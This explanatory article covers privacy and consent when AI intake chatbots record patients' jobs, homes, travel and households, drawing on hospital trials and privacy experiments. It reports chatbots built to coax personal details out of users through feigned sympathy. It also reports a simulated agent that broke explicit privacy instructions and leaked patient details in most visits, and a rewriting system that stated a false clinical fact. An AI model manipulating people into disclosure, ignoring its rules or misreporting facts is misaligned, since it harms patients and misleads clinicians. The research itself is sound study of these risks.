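# Privacy and consent when AI intake systems record patients' occupation, residence, travel and household details

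## What an AI intake system asks and where the answers go

An AI intake system is software that questions a patient in conversation before a medical visit and sends the clinic a transcript or summary of the answers. Most of its questions are about symptoms, but others are about the patient's work, home, travel, household and habits, which doctors call the social history. Doctors have good reasons to want these details, but the details can also single out a patient whose name has been removed from the record. People with no part in the patient's care, such as employers, advertisers and immigration officers, are also interested in this information.

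A paper form has the same questions for everyone and a box for each reply, whereas an AI intake system chooses its next question based on the last answer and accepts whatever the patient types or says. The system runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text. Hospitals and clinics have tried several such systems with real patients, including AMIE in Boston and PreA in western China. AMIE generates questions from its working diagnoses and the gaps in what it has learned so far, rather than following a fixed script (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*).

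An intake conversation can collect details that a form's designer never thought to ask about. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who requests a thyroid test. Follow-up questions reveal several months of tiredness, then poor sleep since a change of shift three weeks ago. A request for a thyroid test has therefore led to a summary for the doctor that includes a detail about the patient's job.

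### Work, home, travel and household

*Making the Diagnosis*, a chapter for clinicians distributed by the US National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC), includes "What kind of work do you do?" among its sample questions for routine intake. Clinicians ask because illness from a workplace usually looks like ordinary illness. Yu's *Taking an Exposure History Case Study*, a course from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, teaches this through three versions of a 52-year-old man with headaches, nausea and angina. In one version, he owns a cleaning firm, but the detergents and ammonia he uses don't explain his symptoms. When the clinician asks about the past week, he describes moving an exhibit at a rayon mill, and his wife prompts him to mention a bottle he broke there. He thinks it held carbon disulfide, a solvent that can cause headaches and mania.

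That exchange also shows how much patients can reveal when they describe their work. By the end, the clinician knows several of the firm's clients and has heard about a chemical spill that the man cleaned up and never reported. Recording only a job title would have protected more of this information, but the clinician would have missed the diagnosis, so Yu advises clinicians to ask about a routine working day and every past job, however short. An occupation often suggests who the employer is and roughly what the patient earns, and a full account of the working day makes both guesses more reliable.

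Clinicians often skip detailed questions about patients' work. Yu cites a review of 2,922 histories taken by 137 medical students, who noted smoking in 91% of cases, occupation in 70% and specific workplace exposures in 8.4%. An AI intake system with time to ask could collect the missing details, and clinics would then hold far more information about their patients' working lives than they do now.

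For residence, a typical question is "Where do you live, and is there any industry nearby?" In another of Yu's versions, the man has retired from advertising and lives two miles downwind of an abandoned industrial site where drums of methylene chloride are buried. The body turns that chemical into carbon monoxide, which can aggravate angina. An address can reveal more when it is combined with other data. Abdallah, Bahroos and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance considerations in the geo-enrichment of an EHR data warehouse*, took the present and past addresses of 554,562 patients of a Los Angeles university health system, all of whom had opted in to research. They converted each address to map coordinates and attached neighbourhood data from six sources, including the US census bureau's American Community Survey. That survey covers income, so an address that a patient gave for receiving post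 can be used to estimate what the neighbours earn.

A travel question might be "Have you been abroad in the past year, and where exactly?" *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* (Huits, Hamer and Libman, 2026), a chapter of the US public health agency's travel manual, advises clinicians to consider malaria in any patient who visited a malarial area within the previous year, because one form of the disease can kill quickly. The exact place matters because malaria occurs in the north-east of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa but not in Cape Town. The dates matter too, because Ebola and similar fevers rarely take more than 21 days to appear.

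The full travel history that Huits and colleagues set out also includes the reason for the journey, such as immigration or visiting friends and relatives. This is medically useful because people who stay with relatives tend to stay longer and go to more remote places, and they have a higher risk of malaria, typhoid and tuberculosis. Someone reading the record for non-medical purposes would learn that the patient has family in a particular country, and perhaps that the patient came from there.

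The question "Who lives with you, and is anyone else ill?" covers the household. Illness in several members can point to an infection or to something in the building. In Yu's remaining version, the man is an accountant whose headaches fade on the drive to work and whose wife has been having more headaches than usual. A cracked furnace part is spreading carbon monoxide through their house. Support at home matters too, and Huits and colleagues advise hospital care for some ill travellers who have nobody to help them if they suddenly get worse. All these answers describe other people. The accountant's clinician has learned his wife's profession, hobby and symptoms without her taking part in the conversation.

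### The Dallas Ebola case

Such a detail helps only if it reaches the person who decides on treatment. On 25 September 2014 Thomas Eric Duncan, who had arrived from Liberia five days earlier, went to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital Dallas with a fever, abdominal pain and a headache. Daniel Varga, chief clinical officer of the hospital's parent company, told Congress that the hospital had received an Ebola alert from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in July (*Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga*, 2014). On 1 August an email reminded hospital leaders that the electronic record contained a travel question for every emergency patient.

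A nurse recorded Duncan's travel. His temperature rose to 103°F during four hours of tests. The hospital then discharged him with treatment for possible sinusitis (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014, *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States*). He returned by ambulance on 28 September. Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola two days later, and he died on 8 October.

Fierce Healthcare's *THR Chief Clinical Officer testifies to Congress about EHR changes* reports that the hospital first blamed a flaw in its record software, then withdrew the explanation a day later. An expert panel brought in by the hospital's leaders reached a conclusion somewhere between the two accounts. Monegain's *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR* quotes its findings. The travel answer was in the flu-screening part of the record, outside the standard screen, and the nurse did not pass it on aloud because it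 was already in the system. The physician did not think travel was important for these symptoms, but did ask Duncan where he was from and got a different answer from the one the nurse had received. Staff also failed to re-examine Duncan before he left, although he had a fever of 103°F, and the panel could not establish why, the broadcaster VOA reported.

Health officials at first traced 48 people who had had unprotected contact with Duncan or his surroundings. Ten had ridden in his ambulance before crews fully cleaned it, and would have escaped exposure if the hospital had admitted him on the first night. Officials eventually monitored 177 contacts of Duncan and of two nurses who caught the virus from him. The nurses' infections are harder to blame on the missed travel history. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's part in the epidemic, attributes them mostly to poor preparation,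 training and use of protective equipment during Duncan's second stay.

Varga told Congress that the hospital afterwards moved the travel question to the patient's first contact with emergency staff, made the answer available to all caregivers from the start, and added a pop-up warning for high-risk patients. To keep the answer from going unread again, the hospital showed it to more people. Anyone who designs an AI intake system has to make the same trade-off between safety and privacy.

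### One answer from chat to secondary use

A hypothetical patient, a nurse with a fever, tells her clinic's AI intake system that she visited her mother in Nigeria last month and lives with her husband, two children and father-in-law.

As the patient types, anyone near her screen can read her answers. Clinic staff may also be watching; in the Boston trial, a physician followed every chat live. The software saves the chat as a transcript, which her doctor and other authorised staff can open. The model then writes a summary of the transcript, and a busy doctor is most likely to read that version. Sorin and Klang want patients to check the summary first. They cite a study of 100 emergency-department notes in which GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. The study used doctors' existing notes, so the figure does not carry over to intake chats. But if the transcript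 included her trip to Nigeria and the summary left it out, her doctor would be in the same position as the physician in Dallas.

Once the clinic files a patient's answer in her health record, specialists, later doctors and billing staff may see it, and her insurer may receive any details that support a claim. Recording the answer as free text does little to protect it, because software can search the text. *Automated Travel History Extraction From Clinical Notes* studies software that finds travel history in clinicians' notes, where it is usually recorded because records seldom have a separate field for it. Such software helps investigators trace an outbreak, but it would work as well for anyone else who obtained the notes.

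The software vendor may hold a further copy on its own servers, where its engineers and support staff may be able to open it. Some vendors send the patient's words to an outside company that runs the language model. Settings and a contract that the patient never sees determine whether that company stores the words and which of its employees can see them. Abdallah and colleagues faced a similar problem with addresses, because an outside mapping service may store every address it receives together with the name of the computer that sent it. They first processed the addresses on a local server, which avoided the disclosure but was slow. They planned to use an outside service later and send the addresses from a machine with a random name, so that the service would still receive the addresses but could not connect them to the hospital.

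The last step is secondary use, meaning any use of patient data other than that patient's care, such as research, advertising, model training or law enforcement. The data is often de-identified first, which means that identifying details are removed or altered so that a record no longer points to a known person. According to Stanford HAI's *How is AI Changing Your Doctor Visit?* (2025), companies can receive de-identified data from intake forms for research, marketing or training AI models. Anyone who buys the data may then read it. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, warns that patients who agree to this may not realise that "de-identification is not anonymization".

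### Quasi-identifiers and k

The nurse's job, household size and journey are quasi-identifiers. None of them identifies her on its own, but each helps to single her out when combined with the others. The usual measure of this risk is k, the number of people in a given population who match a set of details. The smaller k is, the easier the person is to identify, and when k is 1, the details fit only that person.

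Suppose she lives in a district of 80,000 people. One resident in 400 is a nurse, one in 20 lives in a household of five, and one in 100 visited Nigeria last month. The first detail leaves about 200 people. If household size has nothing to do with occupation, the second leaves about 10. If travel has nothing to do with either, the third leaves a tenth of a person:

80,000 × 1/400 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.1

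This is the expected number of other residents who match her. Each has a 1 in 800,000 chance of matching, so the chance that none does is about (1 − 1/800,000)^80,000, or roughly e^(−0.1), which is about 90%. So k is very probably 1, even though each detail on its own matches at least 200 residents.

The multiplication assumes that the three details are independent, which they seldom are in real districts, so using district-wide averages can give too few or too many expected matches. If the local hospital recruits many of its nurses from Nigeria, and one in ten of those in five-person households went back last month, the expected number of other matches rises to about 1, and the chance that she is the only match falls to a little over a third. If instead the hospital cancelled leave and nurses travelled a tenth as often as their neighbours, the expected number drops to 0.01 and she is almost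 certainly unique.

Even when k is 1, the record does not name the patient. Re-identification, or working out whom a de-identified record describes, takes outside knowledge that links the details to a person. A colleague on her ward already knows enough to identify her, though a stranger might need a staff list and a few holiday photographs. Removing the journey would raise the expected number of other matches from 0.1 to 10, but it would also remove the detail that should make a doctor test for malaria. A clinic can keep the journey in her chart and remove it from copies it shares, but researchers who study imported infections want it too. Safe Harbor, one US method of de-identification, uses a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier to remove.

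### Notice, consent and authorisation

HIPAA is the US law whose privacy rule applies to most healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. The GDPR is the European Union's general data-protection law, which forbids processing health data unless a listed exception applies.

A single tick-box on a screen can blur the differences between notice, consent and signed authorisation. To give notice, the clinic only has to tell the patient what it will do with the answers, whereas consent requires the patient to agree. A signed authorisation, as HIPAA defines it, is a detailed permission for a particular use or disclosure. It must describe the information, name who may release it and who may receive it, and carry an expiry date. In some cases it must also state the purpose.

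According to HHS, the US health department, HIPAA does not require a provider to get consent before using patient information for treatment, payment or its own operations. A provider may still ask for consent, and may design the process as it likes. For uses that the privacy rule does not otherwise allow, the provider needs the patient's authorisation, and a general consent is not a substitute. With limited exceptions, the provider may not make treatment conditional on signing the authorisation.

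The nurse may well have clicked "I agree" before her chat began. Under HIPAA, her doctor could have read the answers without that click, but the click would not be enough for the clinic to give her named transcript to a drug company for advertising. Sorin and Klang would go further than the law by having services obtain separate consent before reusing identifiable information to train models. They also want services to tell patients who can read the conversation, how long recordings and transcripts are kept, and whether anyone may reuse them. But their consent rule, like HIPAA, covers only identifiable information. Shah points out that once a company has de-identified the data, HIPAA no longer protects it and others may buy and sell it. If the nurse's name and address are removed, her transcript may count as de-identified even though it still includes her job, household and journey, and no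 one would then need her consent to reuse it.

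## Two hospital trials of intake chatbots, in Boston and western China

Two research teams have reported trials in which AI intake systems questioned real patients before their appointments. Both teams mainly wanted to know whether the systems worked safely and helped doctors. Their papers contain much less about what patients revealed about their lives, or what happened to those answers afterwards.

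### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Google tried its intake chatbot, AMIE, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, from April to November 2025. One hundred adults with a non-emergency complaint each completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who were known to be pregnant, were seeking help with their mental health, or had only a phone to chat on.

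The chat had five phases. AMIE began with the main complaint and basic demographics, then took a history. In the third phase, it tried to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses and summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct mistakes. It then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, and finished by answering any remaining questions.

AMIE's questions depend on its working diagnoses, so a patient with a rash might be asked about work if an irritant is a possible cause, or about travel if a tropical infection is. Of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor or nurse practitioner, 13 had skin problems and 12 had back or neck pain, so questions about work would have been natural in some chats. But Brodeur and colleagues do not report whether any patients were asked about their jobs, homes, travel or households. They also withheld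 the prompts (the model's written instructions), partly for safety reasons.

The form that physicians used to grade the chats does not show whether AMIE asked about travel or household. It has separate items for the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, family history and medication, but none for social history, although one broader item mentions the "psychosocial" side of the complaint. AMIE could have scored well without asking about either topic.

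Before the chat, the researchers' own survey asked patients about their age, gender, race or ethnicity, the languages they spoke at home, and their confidence with medical forms and technology. It did not ask about jobs, addresses, travel or the people they lived with, but the language question still reveals something about a household. Eighty-six per cent of the patients reported speaking English at home, and the other choices included Haitian Creole and Cape Verdean. Either of those two answers would greatly reduce the number of people who match a record, and would suggest where the patient's family came from. The survey was separate from the chatbot's interview, and a clinic using AMIE outside a study would not need it.

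AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so research staff emailed the transcript and summary to the doctor. Doctors and nurse practitioners returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported not having had a chance to read either document. The hospital kept the transcripts in its own cloud storage. A staff member removed identifying details by hand under the Safe Harbor rules, and a second person checked the work before the hospital sent the transcripts to Google for analysis. As with the nurse's transcript, this process could leave details about a patient's job or household in the text.

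Brodeur and colleagues describe the hospital's storage as temporary but do not say how long it lasted. Staff removed names after the chat had ended, by which time a Google Gemini model had already processed the patient's messages. The researchers write that AMIE relies on internal Google infrastructure, but they do not say where the unedited messages went or whether Google kept any of them.

### PreA in Guilin and Gansu

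Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot PreA on a much larger scale in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. From February to April 2025, they recruited patients at two teaching hospitals, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province, and randomly assigned them to use PreA alone, use it with an assistant's help, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 participants.

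People who used PreA alone spent an average of 3.14 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.41 minutes for people who did not use it. Their chats took about 3.5 minutes, with roughly nine exchanges. This saved the specialist a little over a minute per patient, but patients spent about two minutes longer in total describing their problem. Some of the saving came from moving questions into the chat, where software records the answers.

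PreA's records were fuller than the doctors' own. Experts compared its reports with the doctors' notes for 576 participants and rated the histories on a five-point scale. PreA's averaged 4.73 and the doctors' 2.93, and many doctors had written no history at all. An intake report could therefore include a passing remark about work that a hurried doctor would forget.

The report gave the patient's demographics, symptoms, medical history and family history, along with suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. In their article, Tao and colleagues do not list a section for job, home, travel or household, or say whether PreA asked about them. They have kept the raw conversations private to protect the participants.

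The PreA researchers report participants' work status, income and education. Of the 2,069 participants, 1,188 had jobs, 346 had retired and 535 were unemployed. The 770 participants with incomes below 2,000 yuan a month may belong to any of these groups. The researchers also have these details for people who never used PreA, so the chat cannot have been their only source. They used the details to check that the three trial groups were alike and that PreA saved time for both richer and poorer patients. Those are research purposes, so a clinic would need a different reason to ask about a patient's income.

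Each of these categories is broad. Three kinds of work status, three income bands and three levels of education make 27 combinations, or about 77 participants in each if people were spread evenly. But the researchers also recorded the hospital, sex, ethnicity (Han or other) and one of four types of department. Those details multiply the combinations by 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32:

27 × 32 = 864 combinations, and 2,069 ÷ 864 ≈ 2.4 participants in each

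Some combinations would match dozens of people and others only one, and adding age would divide these groups further. This matters because qualified researchers can apply for anonymised data on individual participants, though not the conversations. Tao and colleagues do not say which details the data includes, but they require an ethics review and a signed agreement before they release it, which gives some protection that removing names would not.

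PreA runs on an OpenAI model. The researchers say they anonymised and encrypted all data, but their article does not state whose computers ran the model, whether OpenAI received participants' words, or how long anyone kept them.

### A published list of questions

A smaller Canadian study disclosed more about its chatbot's questions. *Beyond the Waiting Room*, by Li, Gross and colleagues, includes the full intake script they tried with 33 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto in 2023. Its 15 questions cover symptoms, treatment, allergies, past illnesses, family history, and tobacco, alcohol and drugs. None asks about work, home, travel or household. The researchers still describe the script as including social history, so a patient told only that an interview covers "social history" can't tell which parts of their life it will ask about.

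Even a published script doesn't show everything a patient might be asked, because the chatbot could add follow-up questions. GPT-4 added 0.4 per patient on average. For about half the patients, a medical professional secretly played the chatbot, and these professionals added three per patient. A system that follows up as freely as they did would soon depart from the script. A clinic could publish the topics its system may and may not raise, then check a sample of transcripts against that list.

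### Consent in a trial and in routine use

Patients in the Boston trial had several chances to decline. The clinic sent them information through its online portal, a researcher telephoned them, and they then signed an electronic consent form and a HIPAA authorisation. According to Google's own account of the trial, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), patients had ample time to read the study documents. Researchers assured them that refusing would not affect their care. An ethics committee had approved the arrangements. Participants received $25, later raised to $50.

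A physician also watched each chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's camera and microphone stayed off while the patient typed. The physician could stop the chat if there was a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop, but no physician had to do so for any of these reasons. After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors, including one case in which AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

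Most of this would probably disappear in routine use. A patient might receive a link with the appointment reminder and assume that the chat is compulsory. HIPAA does not require consent for treatment, so the patient may never see a consent form. If one does appear, it may be a box to tick before the first question, with nobody to ask what happens to the transcript. Trial participants agree to a study with a stated purpose and an end, whereas patients in routine care agree, at most, to the clinic's usual practice, which the clinic or its software supplier can change later.

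The people who consent to a trial also differ from a clinic's patients as a whole. The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by telephone to take part. Some of the others were ineligible, and Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many refused because of privacy. Even among participants, fewer than half thought the chatbot would keep their information confidential. In interviews, patients asked for clearer information about how their data would reach their doctors. A clinic that sends the chat to everyone will also reach people who declined the trial, and they may trust it less.

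In China, Tao and colleagues approached people in hospital waiting rooms and told them about the study, and everyone who took part gave informed consent. Asking there is convenient, but a person about to see a specialist has less time to think and may worry about seeming difficult by refusing. The researchers did not test whether the setting influenced anyone's decision.

### Whether people tell chatbots more

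Neither hospital trial compared what patients told a chatbot about their lives with what they would have told a person or written on a form. The Boston trial provides only weak evidence, from two patients whom researchers excluded partway through because their concerns turned out to involve pregnancy or mental health. Their charts gave other reasons for the visit, but they raised these concerns with AMIE while a physician watched. They may have withheld the concerns from the booking staff, or the staff may have recorded the reason for the visit wrongly.

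Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, directly tested what people disclose to chatbots. They recruited 502 people online, who were not patients, and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 chatbots. Some chatbots had no instructions to collect personal details. Others asked for them openly, after helping with the user's request, or while offering sympathy and reassurance. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and learned the study's full purpose only at the end.

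Participants told the ordinary chatbots almost nothing personal. All three kinds of prying chatbot obtained significantly more. Country and job title were among the details people gave most often. The researchers also tried a form that invited people to share details in return for a more personalised chat. On the form, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who used a prying chatbot.

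People therefore shared personal details when the chatbot kept asking, and a chat window alone was not enough. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between chats and forms in a clinic, because patients expect a clinic's form to ask personal questions and have a reason to complete it. But patients also expect such questions from a clinic's chatbot, and may be less suspicious of it than these participants were.

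The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than the blunter ones, but participants saw them as the least risky of the three prying kinds and trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots. Participants also lied to them less. Of the 40 people Zhan and colleagues confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter kinds and only four to a sympathetic one.

A patient who feels interrogated and invents an answer about travel could miss a test for malaria, so designers have a good medical reason to make the software friendly. But a friendly manner may also stop the patient from wondering whether a question is necessary. Patients in Boston described AMIE as empathetic, and PreA's designers refined it to be friendly. Neither team reports using that manner to obtain details the doctor didn't need, but a patient would find it hard to tell if another company did.

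In *How Are Patients Using Healthcare Chatbots?*, Hastings (2025) interviewed Matthew DeCamp, senior author of a University of Colorado study of Livi, a chatbot on the UCHealth patient portal. Some patients preferred to ask Livi about mental health or bills because it seemed more private and less judgemental than a person. Asking about a payment plan, for example, can reveal that a patient is short of money. To the researchers' surprise, older patients were more willing to share than younger ones. They associated Livi with their health system and expected the usual medical privacy rules to apply.

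Only one patient in three recognised that Livi was fully automated, and many did not know where their answers went. The study was done a few years ago, before recent advances in chatbots, and these perceptions do not show how much more patients disclosed. But they suggest how an AI intake system could mislead people. Livi's conversations did not go into the health record at the time, whereas an intake system's main purpose is to send patients' answers to the clinic, so a patient who confides in it because it seems anonymous has misunderstood what it is for. DeCamp thinks health systems have a duty to tell patients repeatedly where their data is going and that the chatbot is not a person.

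In the Toronto study, by contrast, all the patients believed they were talking to a machine, but a person read every message. When GPT-4 supplied the replies, a medical professional copied the messages back and forth, ready to remove any identifying details. None needed removing, but a patient who would tell something only to a machine had no way of knowing that a person was reading.

### Relatives who answer, read or overhear

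Patients do not always answer for themselves. In the PreA trial, 449 of the 2,069 participants were care partners, meaning relatives or others who were helping a patient. Of these, 308 were in the two groups that used the chatbot, making up 22% of the participants in those groups. At least 318 of the care partners had come with someone who was seeing a specialist outside the children's department, since only 131 participants in the whole trial were visiting that department.

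When a daughter answers for her father, the record may mix her details with his. She may say that she works nights and cannot watch him, or that she has just returned from abroad with a cough, and both facts could matter to his care. The trial's own data are similarly unclear, because Tao and colleagues report work status and income for every participant but do not say whether care partners gave their own details or the patient's. They report that all participants consented, but do not say whether an adult patient also had to agree when a care partner was the participant.

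Sorin and Klang recommend that the summary identify who reported each symptom, and that carers be able to add observations without replacing the patient's answers. This would help a doctor tell whether the father felt confused or his daughter thought he seemed confused. It would also identify the daughter more clearly in his record, and in Europe she may have data rights of her own. A clinic could limit this by recording her only as "daughter" unless his care depends on her name, employer or address.

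Patients also describe relatives who take no part in the chat, as the accountant described his wife. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, one participant who wanted to talk about relationships with siblings gave the chatbot names, addresses and occupations.

Someone in the household may also read or overhear the interview, though neither trial measured how often this happens. Patients in Boston joined remotely, and Brodeur and colleagues do not report whether they were alone. The supervising physician could see the patient's screen but might not know who else was looking at it. PreA accepted spoken answers, which helps people who find typing difficult but lets anyone nearby hear the answers. Its report also appeared on the patient's phone for the specialist to read, so a relative who borrowed the phone might see it if it stayed there.

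The danger is greatest when a question is about the person listening. A woman whose violent husband is sitting beside her cannot safely say who lives with her and how they treat her. She may give a false answer, which the system passes to her doctor as her own account. If she answers truthfully, he may find the transcript later. A doctor who senses a problem can ask him to wait outside, but a text chatbot cannot reliably detect whether he is in the room.

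Li and colleagues avoided this by giving each patient a laptop in an empty examination room. They also accepted only people who could represent themselves, which a clinic serving frail or very young patients cannot do. For interviews at home, Sorin and Klang suggest letting patients say they would rather discuss a concern directly with a clinician. A note that the patient has "another concern" could itself alert someone reading the summary. A button marked "ask me at the visit" beside every question, including the one about allergies, would reveal less.

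## An emergency-department experiment on what an AI agent passes to an outside model

Neither hospital trial reported exactly which patient details reached the company behind the chatbot's model. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulation built from real emergency-department records.

In the simulation, a small language model inside the hospital managed each patient's case and could consult larger models outside. The small model was an agent, meaning it chose its own next step, such as ordering a test, reading about an earlier visit or writing to a specialist. It never interviewed patients, but the outside models sent it questions about patients' jobs, employers, homes and households, details that an intake interview would collect.

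### Invented details in real records

The records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a de-identified database of emergency visits. Wang and colleagues gave each patient an invented name, job, employer, home address and next of kin. They could then check whether the agent passed these details on, without exposing any real person. They tested the agent on 453 visits by 100 patients, each of whom had at least three visits. For each visit, the agent had to predict the main diagnosis the department recorded and whether the patient went home. If the hospital admitted the patient, the agent also had to predict whether the stay would include a procedure. Accuracy is the average score on these three tasks.

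The agent could write to three outside specialists, all copies of the model GPT-5.6-Luna with different instructions. One interpreted test results. The diagnosis specialist asked what work the patient did, for whom, and what they were exposed to at work. The admission specialist asked where the patient lived, who could look after them at home and how they paid for care. Wang and colleagues told these two specialists to ask such questions and to give a brief medical reason for asking. The experiment therefore shows how an agent handles the questions but not how often a commercial model would ask them.

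A program measured direct disclosure by searching the agent's messages for the invented details. Another language model, acting as an attacker, read all the messages from a visit and noted the patient's demographics, means of arrival, number of earlier visits, vital signs and main complaint. A program then calculated k, the number of patients who matched these details in a registry of all 205,504 people in the database.

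Wang and colleagues also calculated k across all of a patient's visits. If the messages from each of two visits fit 12 people, the patient must be someone who fits both sets of messages, and there may be only one such person. They counted a patient as re-identifiable when k was ten or less, because the US agency that runs Medicare withholds figures for groups of fewer than 11 patients.

### Instructions, rewriting and training

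The simplest of the three systems was an agent with privacy instructions. It was forbidden to reveal a patient's job, employer, relatives or address, even if a specialist asked, and was told to answer that such details were unavailable. It was also told to give an age range instead of an exact age, and to describe vital signs in words instead of numbers.

Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) designed PAPILLON for ordinary chatbot users. Its local model removes private details from each message before sending it to the outside model, then combines the reply with the original question. Wang and colleagues gave their own system, PrivMeSA, the same privacy instructions as the first agent, but also trained it to consult the outside model discreetly. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model.

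| | Instructed agent | PAPILLON | Trained agent (PrivMeSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 52.6% | 59.2% |
| Visits in which any invented detail left the hospital | 94.3% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Job | 69.3% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Employer | 61.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 72.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Address | 42.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Median k, one visit | 12 | 7,265 | 7,916 |
| Visits with k of ten or less | 48% | 1% | 0% |
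| Median k, all visits linked | 1 | 1,183 | 3,588 |
| Patients with linked k of ten or less | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The instructed agent broke an explicit rule in almost every visit. Its instructions also urged it to consult repeatedly, and the specialists gave a medical reason for each personal question, which may have made the questions seem like exceptions to the rule. Linking a patient's visits made the patient easier to identify. Fewer than half of the individual visits narrowed the registry to ten people or fewer, but the combined visits did so for 92% of patients.

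PAPILLON kept employers, relatives and addresses inside the hospital but sent out the patient's job in about a fifth of visits. Its messages also looked safer when each visit was considered alone than when visits were combined, because it rewrites each message without considering what earlier ones revealed. With a smaller local model, Granite 4.2 8B, it passed on an invented detail in 79.9% of visits, and linking narrowed the possible matches to ten or fewer for 91% of patients. PAPILLON's designers had tuned it on single chat messages about job applications, finances and quoted emails. On messages of that kind, it leaked 7.5% of private details and maintained answer quality for 85.5% of queries. Wang and colleagues used the original prompts, so a version tuned on medical consultations might do better.

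Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one case, an 81-year-old woman had arrived short of breath, and a specialist asked about an invasive procedure. The local agent could not confirm whether she had had one, but PAPILLON's rewritten message stated that she had not, and the outside model relied on this.

The trained agent passed on an invented detail in only 4 of the 453 visits, and each time the detail was the patient's job. With Granite as the local model, the agent passed on an invented detail in one visit and was still 58.3% accurate. Linking did not narrow any of the 100 patients to ten or fewer candidates, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare failure. If the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing no cases among 100 patients.

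The trained agent had an advantage in accuracy because the other two systems had no practice on the tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma that never consulted the outside model, and it reached 56.2%, almost the same as the instructed agent. Consulting raised accuracy to 59.2%, mainly by improving diagnosis, although the version that sent nothing was slightly better at predicting who would go home. Sending nothing outside therefore meant a loss of three percentage points of accuracy in this experiment. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 62.3% with the full record.

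### How the training worked

During training, the agent attempted each visit eight times, a program scored every attempt, and the choices in the better attempts were made more likely. The largest part of the score was the share of correct predictions. Keeping the invented details inside the hospital could add up to half as much again, and keeping k high could add slightly less. The program scored k on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 10 matching patients to 100 added as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. It counted all of a visit's messages together.

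An agent could earn full privacy marks by never consulting the outside model. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues gave attempts without a consultation fixed privacy marks, close to those for a careful consultation, so that the decision to consult depended on accuracy.

In a shorter training run with one outside consultant, the researchers tested whether the privacy marks reduced accuracy. An agent trained for accuracy alone was 49.9% accurate and disclosed an invented detail in 40.1% of visits. An agent trained on the full score was 50.2% accurate and disclosed an invented detail in 6.6% of visits.

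In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between pairs of agents and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Across seven models, those that shared more of the information a task needed also leaked more unnecessary information. Leakage rose as much as threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six. They describe this link between ability and leakage as structural, but they did not train their models to withhold details. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that such training can weaken the link, at least when the details are irrelevant to the task.

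The benefit depended on which specialists the agent trained with. Wang and colleagues trained another version with specialists who never asked for personal details, so it never practised refusing a follow-up question. When tested with the usual specialists, it was 58.8% accurate but disclosed an invented detail in 80.8% of visits, and linking narrowed the possible matches to ten or fewer for 81% of patients.

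The main trained agent faced the same specialists, with the same instructions, in training and in the test, so it may do worse if a hospital switches to an outside model whose questions cover other topics. None of the invented details concerned travel, for example, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would keep a patient's recent trip to Nigeria private.

### What the two privacy measures miss

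Jobs, employers and addresses do not affect k, so a message could name a patient's employer and street while k stayed in the thousands. Conversely, an agent from the shorter training run disclosed no invented details, but the clinical facts it sent still allowed linking to narrow 61% of its patients to ten or fewer possible matches.

Someone who knows both the clinical facts and the job can combine them. With PAPILLON, the median linked k was 1,183. If one patient in 400 is a nurse, and nurses are no more or less likely than others to match the clinical facts, adding the job leaves about three people:

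1,183 × 1/400 ≈ 3

The same calculation for the trained agent leaves about nine people, which is below the threshold for re-identification. The agent's 0% for linked k is therefore reassuring only because it disclosed so few jobs.

Both measures can make a system look safer than it is. The program counted a job only if the full title appeared, so a message that described a registered nurse only as someone who "works nights on a ward" would have passed. The training score used the same rule, so it did not penalize such paraphrases. The attacker ignored age ranges when calculating k, although the agent was instructed to send them. If one registry patient in ten fits the stated range, a k of 3,588 falls to about 359. That is still far above the threshold of ten, but a patient with a much smaller k could fall below it. Wang and colleagues also left out visits in which the attacker misread a fact.

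However, k measures the risk from an attacker who can search the hospital's own records of vital signs and complaints. An outside company would rarely have those records. A neighbour or employer would not know the patient's pulse either, but would know the patient's job, street and family. For people like these, the direct-disclosure figures are a better guide than k to whether an intake answer is safe to send.

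### What withholding a real job might cost

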